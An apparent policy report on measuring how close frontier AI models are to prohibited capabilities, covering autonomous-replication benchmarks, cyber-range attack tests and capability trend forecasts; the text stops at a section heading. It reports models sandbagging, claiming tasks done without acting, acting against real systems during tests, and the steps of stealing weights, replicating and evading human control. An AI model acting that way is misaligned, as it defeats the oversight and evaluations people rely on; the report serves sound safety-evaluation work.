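# Measuring How Close AI Systems Are to a Prohibited Capability

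## Yes-or-no limits on AI capability and the idea of distance

A capability limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that forbids AI systems from having a certain ability, such as copying themselves to other computers without human help, regardless of how their owners intend to use it. Few such rules exist so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 24 prohibitions on a capability, compared with 90 on a use of AI and 13 on an outcome. About a fifth of the 24 are binding.

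International debate, by contrast, leans towards limits on capabilities. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international limits (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a ban on AI bioweapons to the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). The next day, three civil-society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

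Campaigners call yes-or-no limits on AI capability "red lines". A line is the point at which a prohibited capability counts as present, and a ceiling is a line that states have agreed no AI system may cross. A line by itself only separates systems that have crossed it from those that have not. It is mostly unsettled whether anyone can also measure how close a system is to the line, early enough for governments to act. Researchers have tried scoring component skills, counting the completed steps of a simulated cyberattack, testing how far models help novices, and tracking the pace of AI progress. Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent in "breakout time", the time Iran would have needed to make enough material for one bomb.

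### The wording of the proposed limits

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings of senior AI scientists, including some from China and the United States. The March 2024 meeting in Beijing produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets five red lines. The first rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself" unless humans have expressly approved it and helped. The others concern systems that unduly increase their own power, that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, that autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial loss, or that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross the other four lines.

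The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025 with the support of more than 300 prominent figures, asks governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. It does not endorse a particular list, but its examples include a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and a ban on deploying systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction.

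All of these are yes-or-no rules, although several contain words of degree ("substantially", "significantly" and "serious"). A model might save a weapons chemist an afternoon or five years, and the Beijing statement does not specify where between the two "substantially" begins to apply. The Global Call's weapons example has no word of degree, so a strict reading would cover any model that answers chemistry questions well.

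This looseness is common. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and a literature review, and judged existing threshold definitions to be "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". Their example is "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon. This threshold addresses the right concern, but it has no number attached, so two inspectors could apply it to the same model and disagree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticizes company policies because most of their capability thresholds have no figure attached.

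Yes-or-no limits are hard to set partly because of the nature of the capabilities themselves. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible limits at a closed session in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, and that this happens along a continuum, so a limit set at any point on it will look arbitrary.

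### What a yes-or-no test leaves out

Suppose a treaty body tests the leading models every January for the ability to copy themselves unaided. The answer is no for three years and yes in the fourth, so the body learns of the ability only after the models have it. The third "no" looks the same as the first, though by then the models may lack only one skill. The results also don't show whether the models are improving quickly or have stalled, so nobody can tell whether there is time to negotiate a response.

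In practice, governments may find out even later. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) reviewed AI developers' legal and voluntary reporting duties and found that information on dangerous capabilities tends to reach governments late, often only when a company puts the model on sale. The EU's AI Act gives a developer up to two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has met the Act's test for high-impact capabilities. Even this fairly prompt notice comes after the model has met the test.

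IDAIS's Beijing statement called for ways to make its lines testable before there was a real risk of crossing them. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice six months later, proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may cross a line or come close to it. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's case that the system is safe before training continues.

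An early-warning threshold is also a yes-or-no test, but it is set to trigger before a system reaches the limit itself. The gap between the two is the margin, and choosing a sensible margin requires a scale on which to mark both points. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a 2022 forum post, says that exact criteria for a dangerous AI may be hard to define, and that grey areas of rising danger are more likely than a sharp edge.

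### How developers build and test frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pretraining, the first and most computation-heavy stage, they expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and training software adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to fit the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later training refines the model, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so reinforcement learning on these subjects can run at a very large scale.

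A growing share of recent gains has come from this later training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A measurement of distance therefore applies to a specific version of a model, with the tools it had, on the date it was tested.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Some are exams with fixed questions, also called benchmarks. In others the model works through a long practical task on a computer. A third approach measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Researchers give one group the model and another group only existing tools, such as the internet, and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people also use the word for beneficial gains, so uplift is not necessarily dangerous.

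Whether a model appears to cross a capability limit depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out its full ability through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target as the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. It also concedes that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which to stop. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation on certain tasks changed results much more than switching from one model version to another. A light test may therefore miss a prohibited capability that someone willing to spend a month on the problem could draw out.

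### Four meanings of distance

People who say that a model is close to a line can mean quite different things.

One meaning of closeness is that the model lacks few of the skills the prohibited act requires. Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, base their proposal on "precursory capabilities", the lesser abilities without which the act is impossible. Their analogy is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief has to pick the lock, which takes skill with tools and knowledge of lock mechanisms. Before that, the thief has to be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. Nuclear safety engineers reason the same way when they trace an accident as a tree of successive events.

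Pistillo and Stix's worked AI example is scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the system's makers did not intend. Farthest from the line, a system can reason about itself and about the existence of oversight. Closer to the line, it can reason that discovery would harm its goals. Closer still, it can hide its abilities in a test, and then do so under strong oversight. Pistillo and Stix present these steps as an illustration, not a finished list, which is fair because the method depends on having the right list. If a listed skill turns out to be unnecessary for scheming, a model can cross the line without it. Counting skills also gives an easy skill the same weight as a very hard one.

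Distance can also be a gap in test scores. Evaluators decide what score they would expect from a system at the limit and subtract the model's current score. This gap is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because ten points may take one training run or several years to gain. Someone also has to justify the score chosen to represent the limit. Jackson and colleagues regard benchmarks as most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or how harmful its use would be.

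That objection leads to a third meaning, added probability or harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm of a success. They do the sum once for a world without AI help and once with it, take the difference, and add up the differences over all types of attack. With invented numbers: 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $1 million of harm per success give $20 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total is $45 million, and the model has added $25 million. The distance is whatever remains between that figure and the most that states would tolerate.

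Anterola and colleagues also account for access, by multiplying the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor. They set the factor at 1 for a model the public can use through an online service. It is lower for a model only vetted customers can reach, and can be higher for one anybody can download and modify. The method has the advantage of measuring very different dangers in one unit, but its inputs are weak. The starting figure for worldwide cybercrime is about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues describe their own settings for the calculation as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

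The last meaning of distance is the time until an AI system crosses the limit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines uses it to argue for urgency, citing expert forecasts that AI systems might replicate on their own over the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. Nobody measures the time to a future event directly, although a date is what a diplomat would most like to have. Forecasters infer the date from a skill count, a score or some other quantity, plus an assumption about the pace of progress, which depends on what developers choose to train next. The time until crossing is also longer than the warning time, which starts only when somebody has a warning they can act on.

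An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a treaty forbids any AI system that can carry out a ten-step attack on a company network without human help. Reviewers expect a system that just reaches this capability to score 90 points on a security exam, and they consider $500 million a year in added harm unacceptable. They then review two models.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Nearer to the line |
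|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skills | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Model A |
| Gap in test score | 30 points | 5 points | Model B |
| Added harm per year | $400 million | $5 million | Model A |
| Forecast time until crossing | 3 years | 8 months | Model B |

The entries in this table are all correct. Model A fails at one step, getting from the office network into the backup servers, and its forecast is long because three successive versions have brought no improvement. But anyone can buy access to it, and criminals who can manage that step themselves use the model for the other nine. Model B is strong on theory and does well in the exam, but it fails four of the practical steps. It does little harm because its developer keeps it in-house. Its last two versions, four months apart, each added two of the missing skills, and two more versions at that pace would add the remaining four.

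A reviewer would start with Model A if worried about this year's losses, or with Model B if they wanted warning that a model may cross the limit. If Model B's developer started selling it to the public, its harm figure could jump without any change in the model's skills or score.

### What a good indicator has to do

A graded indicator is a measurement that can take many values and should rise as a system nears a limit. It is useful to states only if it rises before the system reaches the limit. The most natural measurement is end-to-end success, the share of attempts in which a system completes the whole dangerous task. It often rises too late, because it can stay at zero while the system learns to do one part of the task after another.

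The indicator also has to relate to the line itself, and making it more precise can weaken that relation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study, quotes a participant as saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. For example, a programming test gives a concrete score, but a model could pass it without coming much closer to runaway self-improvement, which is the actual worry. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that benchmarks should fit specific risk scenarios rather than serve as general-purpose gauges.

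Tests also become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when the best models score near the maximum, so it no longer shows progress. If one model scores 97% and its successor 98%, the successor may be slightly better or enormously better, and a review body that relies on the test will see a plateau where there may be none. Any indicator meant to last for the life of a treaty needs harder tasks in reserve and a way to compare old scores with new ones.

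An outsider must be able to repeat the measurement, which is often impossible at present. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies tend to rely on private internal tests, which leaves third parties unable to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Publishing the test questions would not be enough, because two teams that put different effort into elicitation can get different results from the same model. The procedure also has to specify the tools, the computation and the number of attempts.

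Finally, the measurement has to be reliable even when people, and possibly models, have a reason to distort it. A developer who faces restrictions above a certain score has a motive to test half-heartedly. A model may also sandbag, which means performing below its true ability in a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. The deception line in the Beijing statement therefore matters to the other four lines as well, because a system that could reliably mislead its examiners would make those measurements unreliable too.

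These demands conflict, most clearly over secrecy. If a treaty body publishes its test, any laboratory can repeat it, but any developer can also train a model on the questions or train it to fail them. Keeping the test secret makes the scores harder to rig, but governments without access to the test have to accept the scores without checking them.

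## Scoring the component skills of autonomous replication

The first limit in the Beijing statement rules out a system that can copy itself without human approval and help. A system needs several different skills to copy itself across the internet, which is often called autonomous replication, and testers can measure each skill separately long before any system can do the whole task. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, published a set of such tests in April 2025.

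### Four stages and 86 tasks

AISI's *RepliBench* rests on a fault tree, like those of nuclear safety engineers. AISI's researchers put replication at the top, asked what a system would need for it, and split each answer again until they reached skills small enough to test. The tree has four main branches. To replicate in the wild, a system must:

- obtain resources, meaning money or computing power;
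- obtain its own weights, which for a commercial model sit behind the developer's security;
- replicate onto new computers, by installing and starting a working copy there;
- persist, by keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control for a long time.

These stages contain 20 task families with 86 individual tasks (AISI's summary also gives the figure 65). Each family covers one skill, often at several levels of difficulty. In one family, an agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) opens an account with a cloud provider. In another, it must pass a "know your customer" check, in which a financial company asks for proof of identity. A family called Recursive Replication has the agent install a copy of itself on other machines in a network, then tests whether the copy can do the same. AISI ran the tasks in a closed test environment and used simulated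 payment companies and cloud providers where it could.

The scoring rule is pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best of the seven frontier models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 for the hardest versions of the tasks.

This rule is generous. If a model succeeds at a task with probability s on each independent attempt, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − s)^10

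and a pass@10 of 50% needs an s of only about 0.067. A model can therefore reach the 50% mark on a task that it fails 14 times out of 15. Ten tries seems a fair allowance for opening an account, where a failure costs little. It is less fair for stealing weights, because a bungled attempt may alert the developer.

The first results varied widely by stage. Models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed the identity check completely. They also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up from scratch copies that would keep running. AISI expected the identity check to become easier soon, because image generators had improved since the tests.

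Models may have failed some tasks for reasons other than a lack of skill. AISI saw models report a task as done without having taken any action, or notice that the environment was simulated and then refuse to continue. Others skipped subtasks that looked ethically dubious. A score of zero therefore doesn't show whether a model was unable to do a task or declined to do it.

### The scores up to late 2025

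AISI has since repeated the tests on newer models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

The newest scores for each stage date from the third quarter of 2025. The best result by any model was 84% for obtaining computing power, 80% for obtaining weights, 70% for persisting and 46% for replicating onto new computers. These are plain success rates, so they can't be compared with the pass@10 figures from April. AISI describes performance on the two later stages, replicating and persisting, as weak, but the top score for replicating was much lower than the top score for persisting.

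AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. The test tasks are simplified, and a model would have to complete the real ones in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI had also seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. The scores are more than a year old and predate every model released in 2026.

### Average skill and end-to-end success

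The sequence matters because small chances of failure compound. Suppose replication takes four stages and a model succeeds at each with probability p. If the stages are independent, meaning success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next, the chance of completing all four is p⁴.

| Success at each stage | End-to-end success if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
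| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A model that succeeds half the time at each of the four stages completes the chain about once in 16 tries. Raising the success rate at every stage from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 7 percentage points to end-to-end success, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 34. If the component skills improve steadily, end-to-end success therefore stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply.

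Averages hide the worst stage. A model that scores 0.7 at all four stages and a model that scores 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.1 both average 0.7, but the first completes the chain 24% of the time and the second only 7%. If the second model's developer raises the weakest score from 0.1 to 0.7, the average rises only to 0.85, while end-to-end success rises from 7% to 49%. A reviewer therefore needs the score for each stage, and should worry most about a model with a single weak stage.

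AISI's top scores at the four stages average 70%, and their product is about 22%. If the stages are independent, that is the highest rate at which any one model could have completed all four. The best model's actual rate may be lower, because the top score at each stage may belong to a different model.

However, the stages are probably not independent, and success at one could make success at another more or less likely. Stages draw on common abilities, such as keeping track of a long plan or reading an error message correctly, so a model that does well at one stage of a run may do well at all of them. In the extreme case, the same runs succeed at every stage, and four stages with success rates of 0.5 give an overall rate of 0.5 instead of 0.06. Retrying also helps, since an agent that fails to open one account can try elsewhere.

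Other effects lower the odds of completing the whole chain. Examiners start each component test from a clean setup, but in a real chain the agent starts each stage from whatever it left behind at the last one, which may be a badly configured machine or a half-finished installation. If it trips an alarm while taking the weights, defenders will be watching during all the later stages. The multiplication should therefore use the chance of success at each stage given how the agent completed the earlier ones, which separate tests don't measure.

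The last two columns of the table give the lowest and highest overall success rates possible with the same component scores, depending on how success on one component relates to success on the others. For AISI's top scores, the range is 0 to 46%. Scores like these rule out reliable replication on the tested route, but they leave the actual rate very uncertain.

### The claim that AI had already crossed the line

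Four months before AISI released its tests, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that existing systems could replicate themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested agents built on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion.

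The researchers told each agent to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then left it alone. The agent started in a folder that held its own program and weights, on a machine powerful enough to run two copies at once. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. The Qwen agent succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the Llama agent in 5 of 10. Some runs took more than 30 steps. In one failed trial, the agent responded to a possible conflict between programs by shutting down the server running its own model, which ended the attempt.

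Three months later, a larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. Success rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. This time the definition required the copy to run on "a target device which it has access to", and the agent had to log in to that device, transfer the files, get the model working and start the agent program.

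The difference between the December 2024 verdict and AISI's comes mostly from what each team asked the agent to do.

| | Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | AISI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of replication | Starting a separate, working copy | Creating copies that can spread across the internet |
| Weights | In the agent's starting folder | The agent must get them past security measures |
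| Computer for the copy | Provided | The agent must obtain one |
| After the copy starts | A working copy is enough | The agent must keep access and avoid human control |
| Form of the test | The whole task, ten trials per model | 86 separate tasks |
| Verdict | Line "surpassed" | Not yet capable of every component |

The Fudan team supplied the weights and the computer and didn't require the copy to survive opposition. That sets the probabilities of three of the four stages in the chain to 1, so the 90% measures only the remaining stage, replicating onto a computer, and both verdicts can be correct.

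Pan and colleagues would object that their task is the one that matters. A copy with all the functions of the original can copy itself again, unlike a bare model that an agent installs as an exercise, and they observed copies making further copies. They also argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind found less ability in stronger models partly because of weaker elicitation. The published Fudan agent program makes the model plan three steps ahead and write down what it still lacks. But they changed the task as well as the program, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from better elicitation.

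Their claim goes too far as a statement about the Beijing line, because in the main experiment humans gave the order and prepared the machine. But AISI's four stages overstate how far open-weight models have to go, because their weights are free to download and the stage of stealing them is unnecessary.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compares the larger Fudan study with AISI's tests and rates the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It finds the two studies about equally sound and applies a rule that one weak finding for and one weak finding against cancel out. That rule suits studies that give opposite answers to the same question, but it works less well here because one study tested a whole task under easy conditions and the other tested many separate skills under harder ones. The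 assessment covers only models released up to mid-2025.

"Self-replication" has other meanings too. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), researchers gave agents ordinary maintenance jobs on a computer cluster, such as balancing the load, and recorded whether they launched extra running copies of themselves. Cloud software routinely launches copies of programs in much the same way. A treaty that banned self-replication without defining it could cover this kind of copying as well as an AI system spreading on its own across the internet. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, grades replication and persistence in levels instead of using a single yes-or-no definition.

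### Whole-chain tests in 2026

By May 2026, Palisade Research had tested newer models on a more demanding version of the full task, in which the agent had to get a working copy running on another computer. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, a web listing of the results, gives success rates of 6% for Claude Opus 4 (released May 2025), 16% for Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and 81% for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs.

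The jump from 16% to 81% within three months may exaggerate how suddenly ability improved, because a model must pass every stage to complete the task. If the task had four equally hard, independent stages, the three Claude models would have succeeded at each about 50%, 63% and 95% of the time, which is fast progress but far less abrupt than the end-to-end figures. More gradual improvement also fits AISI's component scores, which had been climbing for two years before the full task became easy.

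The 81% needs qualifying because, according to the website Live in the Future, the closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, installed a copy of the open-weight model Qwen instead of themselves. Under a strict definition, then, Opus 4.6 did not replicate. It started a different AI system on a computer it had broken into, which a government might well consider just as bad. Two open-weight models did copy their own weights, in 33% and 19% of runs. The agents had instructions to replicate, and the target computers were deliberately easy to break into.

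*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, studies self-replication on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect such a replicator to be slow, taking days to double in number, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point to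 switch off.

AISI's *Incident Report* and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describe cases from 2026 in which AI agents acted against real systems on the internet while being tested. Reaching an outside system is part of replication, but an agent can do it without copying anything.

### What a failed component can rule out

AISI concludes from its tests that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It doesn't claim the reverse, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate.

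An invented example shows why failing a component test can be more informative about whether a model can replicate than passing them all. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 can replicate. Suppose that 90% of the capable models pass every test, and so do 30% of the incapable ones. Then 580 models fail at least one test, and only 20 of those (about 3%) can replicate. Of the 420 that pass every test, 180 (43%) can replicate.

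The reassurance depends on very few capable models failing a test. If half of the capable models failed, their share of the failures would rise from 3% to 15%. This could happen if a listed skill is unnecessary. An agent that spreads across hijacked television boxes never has to rent a computer or prove its identity, so failing the identity check would not matter. A human accomplice could also pass the check on its behalf. AISI allows for this by limiting its conclusion to the model of replication it considered, and the 2026 results suggest that this model left out at least one plausible route.

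Half-hearted testing or a model that hides its ability would have the same effect, and AISI had already seen models avoid tasks. Even without either problem, a failed test may only mean that success is rare. An agent with a 6% chance of completing the chain has close to even odds of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and a widely used model gets far more than ten. A treaty body that relied on component tests would therefore have to redraw the fault tree whenever someone found a new route, and state how low a success rate must be to count as "can't".

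The other half of AISI's reasoning has held up better. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, small models performed many of the steps but failed to join them together. Establishing the full capability requires testing the whole chain against realistic defences, which AISI lists as future work. But a fully realistic test would mean letting a system try to escape human control on real networks. Uuk and colleagues conclude that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to produce evidence that fully applies to the real world.

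## Counting the steps of a simulated cyberattack

The Beijing statement also rules out AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause serious financial loss. This ability is easier to test from end to end than replication, because examiners can build an imitation company network, known as a cyber range, and let a model attack it. The model attempts every step of the attack in a single run, and if it fails, the examiners can still record how far it got.

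### How the range works

AISI's range "The Last Ones" (Folkerts et al., 2026) imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Its builders planted a route through the network, from a first foothold to a protected database, and divided it into 32 steps, each a definite piece of progress that leads to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser scale that groups the same steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route.

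The examiners give the model a goal and access to the network, then let it work until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens. Tokens are short pieces of text, and limiting them limits computation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Results keep improving as the token limit rises, so a fair comparison requires the same limit for every model.

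Each series of runs produces two figures. The average number of steps completed, from 0 to 32, reflects partial progress. The number of full completions, usually out of ten runs, measures end-to-end success.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Anterola and colleagues compiled the results up to April 2026. The last two rows of the table come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

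| Model | Released | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
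| Most capable US models | by July 2026 | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

Some of these entries are weaker than they look. AISI ran Opus 4.5 to the full 100 million tokens only five times, and the other runs stopped at 10 million. Anterola and colleagues pair Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps with six completions, but the two figures belong to different versions of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the 22-step average with three completions. AISI then received a newer version, which completed six of ten runs and also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", that the earlier version had failed to solve. A treaty body that tested models only when they were announced would have missed this improvement.

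The range is also much easier to attack than a well-defended network. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Continuing such a series depends on running the tests safely. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

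### What a reviewer could have concluded in February 2026

A reviewer in February 2026 would have seen averages of 1.7, 11 and 16 steps, and no completions. The rise was clear enough to justify closer study, but a simple projection would have given too late a date. The best average rose by five steps between November and February. At that pace, the remaining 16 steps would have taken almost ten more months, until about December, but the first full completion came in April.

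The projection fails because a model can finish the route once while averaging fewer than 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three runs. Kimi K3 averaged 17, only one more than Opus 4.6, and finished one. In hindsight, Opus 4.6's average of 16 was much closer to a first completion than "halfway" suggests.

The steps also differ in difficulty. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a stall like this doesn't show whether the model lacks the security skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. If one hard step blocks several easier ones, a small improvement in skill can add many steps at once.

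The lack of completed runs was also weak evidence. At the 95% confidence level, ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. A model that succeeds one time in five has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but getting the upper limit below 5% would take 72 runs without a success. At $85 a run, that would cost about $6,100, which a government institute could easily afford.

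In February, a careful reviewer could have concluded at most that the best model usually got about halfway through a weakly defended network, might already be able to finish occasionally, and could start finishing regularly after one good upgrade.

### Why equal averages can hide different completion rates

In Anterola and colleagues' compilation, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both average 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 has two completions and Mythos Preview has six. Much of this difference comes from mixing versions of Mythos Preview. The version that averaged 22 steps finished three runs, against two for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI later reported that GPT-5.5 also finished three of ten runs. Chance could also explain a good part of the gap. If two equally able models had eight successes between them in 20 runs, the split would be six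 to two or more uneven about one time in six.

But the average can also conceal a real difference. Suppose a share f of the runs complete all 32 steps and the others stop after s steps on average. Then

average steps = 32f + s(1 − f)

A model that averages 22 steps over ten runs could finish two of them and reach about step 19 or 20 in the other eight. Another model with the same average could finish six runs, the most this average allows, and stop at about step 7 in the other four. The first model usually gets well past halfway but rarely finishes, while the second tends either to fail early or to finish.

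By the same calculation, February's average of 16 steps was compatible with anything from zero to five completions in ten runs. A reviewer would learn more from a list of the step at which each run ended. If many runs end at the same step, one obstacle is stopping the model, and examiners can test the model on that obstacle separately.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Another of AISI's cyber measures does use a natural unit, time. AISI keeps a set of shorter security tasks and assigns each one the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete with an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

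In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

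The February estimate did not depend on any one earlier model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each in turn. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models on a different set of tasks, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2 months. These estimates of past progress agree fairly well, but they can be used to predict when AI systems will reach a future capability only if the pace holds.

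The models also saturated the task set. It contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this limit low because without it the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The measure was therefore least precise when the models improved the most.

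### A ladder of common floors

Anterola and colleagues propose using results like these to set floors, or minimum thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards at every company. They cite the events of April 2026, when a common floor would have applied to two models that company policies treated differently. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability under its own policy and added safeguards. Mythos Preview had the higher completion rate, but Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no formal response under that policy.

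The proposal has three rungs, each for a more dangerous kind of ability:

- completing The Last Ones at least some of the time, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed test set-up;
- finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software without human help;
- breaking into hardened targets from start to finish without human help.

For the middle rung, Anterola and colleagues suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built on known flaws in real software. The best system they cite succeeded about 20% of the time. They judge that AI systems have already passed the discovery part of this rung for open-source software, because one automated pipeline had found 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

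If the prohibited capability is breaking into hardened targets, the lowest rung is an early-warning threshold, and the other rungs mark stages between that warning and the prohibited capability. But models may not reach the rungs in order. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis in which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting weaknesses, while its lead in finding them was less clear. They therefore track the two skills separately.

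### The statistical rule for the lowest rung

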